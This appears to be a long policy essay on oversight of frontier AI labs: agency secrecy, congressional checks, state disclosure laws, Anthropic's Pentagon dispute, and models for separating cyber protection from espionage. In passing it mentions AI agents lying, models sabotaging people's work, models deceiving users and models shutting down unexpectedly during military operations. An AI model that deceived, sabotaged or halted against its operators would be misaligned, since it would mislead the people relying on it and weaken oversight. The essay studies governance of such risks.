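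Publishing "at once" should still allow time for urgent repairs. Google's own security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Before AISI published its report in August, it told GitHub what had happened and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind, which took only a week.

Sometimes it is dangerous to publish even the conclusion. In cryptography, a rival who learns that a weakness exists can work out where to search for it, as the speculation after the NSA's warning showed. Officials might then have to delay publishing any of the research, but they would seldom need to do this for a report that an AI agent had lied.

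Readers also have to trust that the public summary is fair. An outside reviewer can help by reading the full report and publishing an opinion on what was removed. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR asked for further evidence, both organisations revised their documents, and METR's published review discussed the redactions. A government could give redacted and unredacted reports to several reviewers, including some it didn't choose.

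A review date is useless if officials can easily postpone it. Under the 2009 order, an official who can't set an earlier date normally classifies information for ten years. Ten years ago, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety research should therefore be published on its review date unless an official gives a written reason not to, which the outside reviewers should be able to read.

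The system for sharing the withheld details also has to be set up before anyone needs it, which did not happen with the flu papers. Governments and labs could agree in advance on a list of people who may read the details, including researchers from rival labs and foreign institutes, and on how quickly to add someone who asks.

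## Who can check the agencies, and whether a lab can refuse them

An agency's promise to publish safety findings, or to keep what it learns from a lab away from its own hackers, is worth little unless someone can find out when the agency breaks it. Several outside groups can see part of the agencies' dealings with labs. The lab itself usually sees more, but that helps only if it is in a position to refuse the agency.

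### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The act doesn't cover a company's own files, so requesters can learn about a lab's dealings only from the letters, contracts and reports that an agency holds. Agencies may withhold classified information, companies' trade secrets and anything that another statute protects. One unusually broad statute, Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, lets the NSA withhold information about its activities without showing that disclosure would do harm.

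An agency that withholds records normally has to admit that it has them. If admitting this would reveal a secret, the agency can reply that it will neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this reply to a journalist who asked about its efforts to keep the story out of the news.

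In February 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for records of any agreement with Google after the Chinese intrusion, and of their communications about encrypting Gmail. The NSA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it had such records. EPIC sued, arguing that some of them, such as any unsolicited letters from Google, could not be secret because they would reveal nothing about the NSA's activities.

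The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NSA in May 2012. It reasoned that the agency looks for weaknesses in commercial products because the government uses them. If the NSA confirmed or denied having records about Google's security, an attacker might learn whether the agency had noticed a threat and taken it seriously. The court also thought that companies might stop contacting the NSA if their letters could become public. The agency didn't have to search for the records before refusing.

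The same reasoning would apply to a frontier lab. It has some merit, since a foreign service that had just broken into a lab would like to know whether the NSA was helping the lab. But the NSA could give the same reply whether it had advised the lab well, advised it badly or never spoken to it.

The reply becomes harder to defend once officials have discussed the subject in public. In 2013 the same court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already talked about the strikes. The CIA then admitted that it had records and withheld nearly all of them. Since the NSA has announced that AI companies told it about weaknesses in encryption, a requester might force it to admit it has records on the subject, but probably wouldn't get to read them. A request to CAISI might produce more, because the Commerce Department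 has no equivalent of section 6. Britain's freedom of information law doesn't apply to GCHQ or MI5.

### Inspectors, auditors, whistleblowers and reporters

The NSA's inspector general can read classified files and question staff, and so could check whether a red-team report on a lab had reached the agency's hackers. In 2013 the inspector general told a senator about 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, some of them to spy on lovers. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the public sees little of their classified work. The president can also dismiss them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but didn't reinstate them.

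GAO, which audits for Congress, can examine how the Commerce Department runs CAISI or how the Treasury runs Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It has much less power over the NSA. Intelligence agencies are supposed to cooperate with its audits but may withhold their sources and methods, and GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

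An employee who sees an agency break its word can tell the inspector general or, through a set procedure, the intelligence committees in Congress. In the early 2000s, Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance project. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped them all the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. He did not go to prison, but few people at an agency or a lab would want to go through what he did.

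Reporters have revealed most of what the public knows about the cryptography pause. They find out things that no other outsider does, but they can't demand documents, and their sources choose what to reveal. That is partly why the published accounts still disagree on whether all three labs complied.

The courts can demand documents, but someone first has to bring a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the people suing couldn't show that the agency had intercepted their messages or was about to. A lab's customers would probably have the same problem. The lab is better placed, since it knows what officials have asked of it. But Executive Order 14409 gives it no rights to enforce, so it would have to rely on a statute, a contract or the Constitution.

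### The committees in Congress

Defenders of secret programmes reply that voters don't need to see them because elected legislators already do. The House and Senate intelligence committees have cleared staff and influence over budgets, and the law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees learn things that nobody else outside the executive branch would. Senator Warner knew about the test of Mythos on classified systems, and in 1978 the Senate committee investigated the NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard and published a summary.

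That summary also shows how much the committees depend on what agencies tell them, because its account of who designed the cipher is hard to reconcile with what an NSA official said in 2011.

Technical programmes are especially hard for legislators to judge. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, but did not let him consult his staff or outside experts. He wrote to the vice-president that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. A legislator briefed on a new attack on encryption, or on an AI model's score on a classified benchmark, could face a similar problem.

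Those who understand a secret programme may not be allowed to tell the public about it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry if they learned how the government secretly interpreted one surveillance law. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't lawfully say why. Three months later, Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. A court found the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year.

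The committees can be thorough when they have time. Senate staff spent about five years investigating the CIA's interrogation of prisoners and read more than six million pages. The summary came out in December 2014, almost six years after the interrogation programme ended. On that timetable, a report on how the NSA tested a model in 2026 would appear long after the model had gone out of use.

Sometimes an agency doesn't answer. Wyden's office said in 2020 that the NSA had told his staff about a "lessons learned" report on its compromised random-number generator, but had later said it couldn't find the report.

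The committees' record suggests that they are worth having but not enough on their own. They have rarely stopped a secret programme before someone leaked it, and they have been weakest on the kind of technical questions that AI raises.

### What the order leaves out

Executive Order 14409 adds very little to these checks. The text in the Federal Register doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public how many models the NSA has examined, how long the examinations took or what happened to the models. The older duty to inform the intelligence committees still applies, but officials could argue that testing a company's product isn't an intelligence activity.

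Officials presented the unpublished framework to companies in August, when lawmakers were already criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that outsiders can't see which organisations are helping to shape the framework.

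The day after the presentation, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a way to judge it. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She argues that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about how they do it:

- What makes a model "covered"? She would keep the test itself classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence.
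- How long can a review last? When the time runs out, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it and give their reasons.
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria? About 100 organisations had it when she wrote, and nobody had published the rules for choosing them.
- What can a developer do about a wrong decision? It should get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and be able to appeal to a different authority.
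- What will the public learn, and when? She wants yearly figures on the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

The last proposal would be the easiest to adopt. A hacker would learn almost nothing from a statement that the NSA reviewed nine models in 2027 and delayed two, but it would show whether the agency has been secretly rejecting models. The first proposal would be harder to adopt. De Mooy points to export rules, which for decades used public thresholds such as the length of an encryption key while the government's own methods stayed secret. Hacking ability has no such simple measure. She suggests using computing power as a rough screen but admits that developers can get around it.

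Even a badly designed order may be better than none. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) defended an earlier draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, arguing that without an order, officials would still get access to models through case-by-case private arrangements. The order at least names the official who decides which models are covered. But as long as the framework stays unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether officials follow it or still make private arrangements.

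### What the states require

State laws require labs to disclose some things that the order doesn't. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report one. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

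None of these laws can force the release of a classified result, because federal secrecy law overrides them. California's law also lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security or to comply with federal law. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lab doesn't have to assess what might happen if the NSA used its model for an attack. The law also appears not to apply where it directly conflicts with a federal contract.

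A redacted document may still reveal that something is missing, because the developer has to describe each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the NSA found that a model was dangerous, the lab could leave out the finding but couldn't safely announce that outside testers had found nothing wrong. A silent theft of model weights is less likely to become public, since California counts it as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured.

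These laws apply to the labs but not the agencies, so an Illinois auditor could ask a lab about its security but couldn't ask the NSA what it did with a red-team report.

### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

No law specifically requires a lab to accept an agency's protection or to submit a model for testing. The best evidence of the consequences a lab might face for refusing comes from a dispute over military use.

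American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

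On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to give in. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally applied the supply-chain label under two laws. The day after it finished doing so, an under secretary emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

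The two laws led to two court cases, which have gone differently so far. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one label on 27 August, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

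On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. The law behind the label covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow, so the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

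Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that under the majority's reading any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. It has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is fair. The Pentagon is entitled to avoid buying a model that could get soldiers killed by refusing an order in battle, but it can do that without labeling the seller a security risk. If the ruling stands, a lab that writes firm limits into a government contract, such as a right to cut off an agency that misuses its model, may give officials grounds for the same label.

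The ruling may not stand, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It had received no decision by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

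### How free a lab is to say no

Anthropic survived its refusal. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. But Judge Lin's earlier, temporary order had blocked most of the measures within weeks, and the company's valuation rose. The NSA kept using Mythos, and the court noted in August that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on the model. The government found it hard to shun Anthropic because it badly wanted Mythos, and it would have much less trouble shunning a lab whose models were second best.

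The June memorandum's clause on ending contracts makes part of this pressure a standing policy. The clause covers ending contracts "for default or for convenience" with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The government generally pays for work already done when it ends a contract for convenience. If it ends one for default, it may charge the company for the cost of a replacement, and the default can count against the company when it next bids.

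Refusing one red-team exercise would hardly be a pattern of conduct, and the memorandum's section on protection refers to "willing" companies. But the memorandum also sets a policy that national security staff should get the best models without delay. An agency could decide that a lab that repeatedly refused to give early access was obstructing that policy. The lab could challenge the decision in court, but it would lose the contract first.

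A contract can also make it harder for a lab to complain to Congress. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring explain that contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep internal discussions confidential. If a committee asked a lab whether the NSA had pressed it to delay a model, the agency's superiors would hear about the question immediately and might be able to block part of the answer.

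The largest labs may not often want to refuse. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that they gain from a voluntary scheme because they help to write its rules, become "trusted partners" and make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. No large lab has openly refused testing, but if this argument is right, that is poor evidence either that officials forced labs to accept it or that the scheme serves the public, who had no part in the bargain.

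The telephone companies faced a similar choice after the attacks of September 2001, when the NSA asked several of them for customers' calling records without a court order. Qwest refused because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the agency had withheld contracts to punish an earlier refusal. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, for which he went to prison. Much of the evidence was classified, so outsiders have not been able to test his claim. Customers sued companies that they believed had cooperated with the NSA's surveillance. In 2008 Congress gave those companies retroactive immunity, and the courts dismissed the cases.

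## Arrangements that keep protection apart from espionage

A lab would have less reason to refuse protection from an agency that did not also spy. Some governments have set up separate defensive agencies for this reason, while others keep defenders and spies in one agency and try to partly separate their work. For a lab, these arrangements differ mainly in whether the protector also spies, what it publishes, who can challenge it and how much secret knowledge it can use.

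### The split that the NSA avoided

After Snowden's leaks, President Obama asked five outside advisers, including a former deputy director of the CIA, to review American surveillance. In December 2013 they recommended turning the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. They worried that people who find a flaw they can use to spy on a device will be reluctant to see that flaw fixed. They also wanted different people to run the NSA and Cyber Command.

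Obama did neither, and in February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced a reorganisation that merged the defensive directorate with the eavesdropping one. He argued that attackers and defenders need many of the same skills and learn from each other's work. The agency partly reversed the merger in October 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, which still answers to the same director as the agency's eavesdroppers.

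In January 2020 the new directorate publicly reported a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital signatures, even though the NSA could have used the flaw for spying. That August it joined the FBI in publishing a detailed description of a hacking tool used by Russian military intelligence. A defensive agency with no spies might never have learned enough to write it. But the NSA chose which cases to disclose, and outsiders can't compare them with the flaws and tools it kept secret.

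### Britain, Germany and France

Britain gave its cyber defenders a separate identity but kept them inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in October 2016 with its own chief executive and an office in London, away from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. Because it is part of GCHQ, it can use the agency's secrets without asking another organisation for them. It also publishes far more than the rest of GCHQ. Its 2025 review, for example, recorded 204 "nationally significant" attacks in a year, up from 89 the year before.

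People who believe that GCHQ has spied on them unlawfully can complain to a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangements under which GCHQ received intercepted data from the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them. A lab that received dishonest advice from the NCSC would find it much harder to bring a case, because it would first have to discover the dishonesty.

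AISI, the civilian tester, is outside GCHQ, so a lab can have a model tested by people who don't spy. AISI can't compel a lab to hand over a model. It publishes many of its results, including embarrassing ones, and Britain's freedom of information law applies to its ministry. However, British intelligence agencies have reportedly used AISI to get access to Mythos.

Germany separated protection from espionage in 1991 by creating the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a civilian agency under the interior ministry that grew out of the code-making office of the foreign intelligence service. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI advised Germans to replace antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Kaspersky sued to stop the warning, and two courts ruled against it within about six weeks. Journalists later used Germany's freedom of information law to obtain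 hundreds of pages of the BSI's files, which suggested that politics had influenced the warning. By contrast, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center requested the NSA's records on Google, it could not learn whether any existed.

The separation is incomplete, because the interior ministry oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service as well as the BSI, and the minister may want the BSI to help them spy. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik reported, from internal documents, that the BSI had helped the police develop software for secretly searching suspects' computers, although the BSI had denied working on it.

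France separates protection from espionage more fully. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, dates from 2009 and answers to the prime minister through the office that coordinates national security, while the main foreign intelligence service belongs to the armed forces ministry. ANSSI can impose security rules on companies that run vital services, and since 2018 it has been able to install detection equipment on some private networks during serious threats. The telecoms regulator, which neither gathers intelligence nor uses it, oversees how ANSSI uses this detection power. The national security coordination office also helps to run France's AI safety institute, which brings together ANSSI and several civilian research bodies.

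CAISI is the American body closest to these civilian agencies. It doesn't spy, and its records should be easier to obtain than the NSA's. But it works with the intelligence agencies, has a small budget and has stopped publishing its research on models. A lab that gives it an unreleased model should ask for a written list of which other agencies' staff may use the model and for what purposes.

### The centre that inspected Huawei

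Britain has also tried an arrangement in which the company being inspected pays for the inspectors. BT, Britain's largest telephone company, began buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the mid-2000s. Officials worried that the equipment might contain hidden ways in for Chinese spies, or flaws that anyone could exploit. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to let British experts examine its products and their source code.

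Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who were British and held Developed Vetting clearances. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that this amounted to Huawei policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff instead. The government kept them on Huawei's payroll, partly because this gave them easier access to the company's code, but gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing the centre's senior managers.

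An oversight board followed in 2014, chaired first by a GCHQ official and later by the head of the NCSC. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and the telephone companies that used the equipment. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering in the centre's work. The board published a report every year from 2015.

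The board's report of March 2019 was very critical. Software for one type of mobile phone mast contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free program for encrypting connections, in four different versions. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws. An engineer fixing one of those flaws would have had to find every affected copy and could easily have missed some. Huawei had cut the number of copies to six in a later version, but programmers had also used known unsafe functions throughout the code.

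The centre also could not show that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Source code is translated into the program that a machine runs, and Huawei's process for doing this was so untidy that the centre could not reproduce the same program from the same source. It therefore could not rule out that Huawei had shown the inspectors one version and sold another.

The board found no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. It could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering, but the board had seen nothing that made it confident the plan would work. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

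Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to replace its chips, and the NCSC doubted it could vouch for the replacements. The centre had not caught Huawei spying, and its public reports had not made the company fix its engineering. But the reports gave telephone companies and legislators detailed evidence about products they could not have inspected themselves.

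### How far the design fits an AI lab

The Huawei design is attractive for a frontier lab because the lab could use classified intelligence without giving up its own secrets. Cleared staff in a centre on the lab's premises could read a classified warning about tampered hardware, then check the lab's machines for it. The NSA would not need a copy of the weights or a map of the network.

Oversight would have to change for an AI lab. GCHQ's cyber arm chaired the Huawei oversight board, so a spy agency was well placed to learn about unrepaired flaws in equipment that Huawei also sold abroad. Snowden documents published in 2014 showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network and wanted to exploit its products. There is no public evidence that the centre's findings helped anyone do this. But a lab with many foreign customers would do better with a chair from AISI or CAISI, and with an agency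 representative who could advise but not take reports back to the agency. The telephone companies' seats could go to hospitals or banks that depend on the lab's models.

Parts of the inspection would be easier. The centre could show that the model tested is the model on sale by calculating a short digital fingerprint from the tested weights and comparing it with a fingerprint of the weights on the lab's servers. Fingerprinting two terabytes of weights at a gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. But the lab may change the weights every few weeks, and it can change the filters and instructions around them at any time, so the fingerprint would have to cover the filters and instructions too.

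Understanding the model would be harder. Experts can find an unsafe function by reading Huawei's code, but nobody can tell from a model's trillion weights whether it will lie. The centre would mostly have to run experiments, which can miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A yearly report would also be too slow for models that may be on sale for only a few months, so it would be better to publish one at each major release.

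Requiring security clearances would keep many of the best AI researchers out of an American centre, since most foreigners can't get them. A lab could limit this problem by using cleared staff only for work that needs government secrets and leaving the rest to other outside assessors.

### Assessors who move in

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to admit such assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

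None of the four is an intelligence agency, so a lab can show them a weakness without wondering whether they will use it to break into foreign networks. They can also notice things a short test would miss, such as a safety warning that managers ignored.

Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. The arrangement could go wrong in the same way that bank supervision has. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her in 2012. In some of those meetings, her colleagues seemed anxious not to upset the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her for her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit.

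Bank examiners have legal authority, but METR and the others depend on the labs' consent, and a lab that disliked a report could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. They also have no special access to government secrets, so they are better placed to judge whether a model deceives its users than whether a foreign spy agency has targeted the lab.

These designs compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Does the protector spy? | What it publishes | Who can challenge it | Secret knowledge |
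|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | Advice and some warnings | Its inspector general, committees in Congress, courts in rare cases | The most |
| NCSC | It is part of GCHQ, which does | Advice, a yearly review | A judicial commissioner, a tribunal, a committee of Parliament | Close to GCHQ's |
| AISI | No | Many test results, reports on its own accidents | Parliament, people requesting records | What agencies share |
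| BSI | No, but it has helped the police do so | Warnings, a yearly report | Courts, people requesting records | What agencies share |
| ANSSI | No | Technical reports and advice | Courts, the telecoms regulator | What agencies share |
| CAISI | No, but it tests with agencies that do | Methods, but few recent results | Congress and its auditors, people requesting records | What agencies share |
| Huawei centre | No, but GCHQ's cyber arm led the oversight | A yearly report by its board | The board, including telephone companies | Enough for its cleared staff to do their work |
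| Resident assessors | No | Reports with some redactions | Other researchers, the lab itself | None from government, as far as is known |

The agencies that know the most secrets are generally the hardest for outsiders to challenge. The Huawei centre came closest to combining secret knowledge with regular public reports.

### Cleared outsiders, published criteria and expiry dates

Another approach leaves the NSA in charge but lets someone independent see its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The objection slightly overstates his power, since other agencies help build the benchmark, but no outside expert checks his decisions.

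The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources, but it thinks this is manageable.

These centres would be more independent of the labs than of the government. They work under contracts with the Defense Department, and one on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does mathematical research for the NSA. They might well catch a faulty scoring program, but they would be less likely to say publicly that their sponsor had set the threshold unfairly.

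A panel that answers to neither side has done better. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body whose members hold clearances, examined the NSA's collection of telephone records after Snowden revealed it. In January 2014 it published a long unclassified report in which a majority of its members concluded that the programme was illegal. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A similar board could check how the NSA scores models, but its members would need protection from dismissal. Trump removed three of the privacy board's members in January 2025, leaving it with too few to act officially.

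The federation wants NIST to publish what an organisation must do to qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access to a model. The criteria would describe functions, such as running critical infrastructure, and would reveal nothing about the benchmark. Without needing a clearance, a hospital could then check whether it qualifies, and an excluded company could point to the rule that officials had broken.

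Secrecy could also come with an expiry date, which the graded release of safety findings depends on. American law already has a similar limit on secrecy imposed on individual companies. The FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter and forbid the company to disclose the demand. Since 2015 the FBI has had to review these bans at set points, and a company that objects can make the government go to court within 30 days to defend the ban. Yahoo and other companies have since published letters they once had to keep secret. A lab could ask for the same terms before agreeing to keep quiet about a delayed model, so that officials would have to justify a longer silence to a judge.

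### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should have. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

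The accord creates no legal duties, though according to its text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing".

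The executive order that Trump signed the same day made his preferred name for AI official and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but it did not change who tests models.

By itself, the accord would move some checking from the spy agencies to a private auditor that doesn't break into foreign networks. It would do little for the public, because the auditor reports to the company's directors and no duty to tell anyone else appears in the published accounts.

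Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden role in AI safety had almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

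The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

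Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows this model well from running the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But the Director of National Intelligence has no power over AI companies comparable to the commission's legal power over stockbrokers.

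Together, these changes give the labs more responsibility for checking themselves and bring the intelligence agencies closer to what the checks find. The reporting system matters most, because labs would report their jailbreaks through an official at the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command. CAISI or CISA could receive the same reports, and neither has hackers of its own. The Pentagon is also still defending its supply-chain label on Anthropic in court, which gives Anthropic another reason to be careful about what it reports.

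A practical advantage of the arrangement is that Clayton's own office does little spying, and he can tell the agencies beneath him to share what they know. If he used that authority mainly to get warnings to labs, the task force could strengthen labs' protection without giving the agencies much in return. But the known plans deal more with what labs should tell the government than with what it should tell them.

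### What separation costs

A protective agency that does no spying depends on others for secret intelligence. In December 2017 a foreign intelligence service warned Germany that hackers had got into the government network, which the BSI was responsible for protecting. The hackers seem to have been there for months. The BSI could still receive secret intelligence despite its separation from espionage, but it could act only after a spy agency had decided to share it.

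Even a short delay in warning a lab can matter a great deal. Suppose the NSA learns of a planned theft that is equally likely to begin at any moment in the next ten days. If passing the warning through a separate civilian body takes two extra days, another 20 percent of such warnings will arrive too late. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the NSA would spend some of that time deciding how to protect its source even if it dealt with the lab directly.

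Separation also means paying for two sets of experts. The NSA already has many of the people who understand both code-breaking and network defence, and CAISI could hire few of them on its budget. The NSA could lend CAISI officers to fill part of the gap, provided they took none of the lab's files back with them.

A rule on warnings could reduce the delay further. Since 2015 a directive from the Director of National Intelligence has required American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. The directive has exceptions, including one for protecting sources, and outsiders can rarely check whether the agencies obey it. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, a press freedom group asked the agencies whether they had known of a threat to him, but they refused to confirm or deny having any records.

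Clayton could issue a similar directive covering plans to steal model weights or recruit a lab's staff. It could require the agency to send a usable warning to a civilian body within a day or record in writing why it had not. An inspector general could then count the late warnings to show how much protection the labs were losing by not dealing directly with intelligence agencies.
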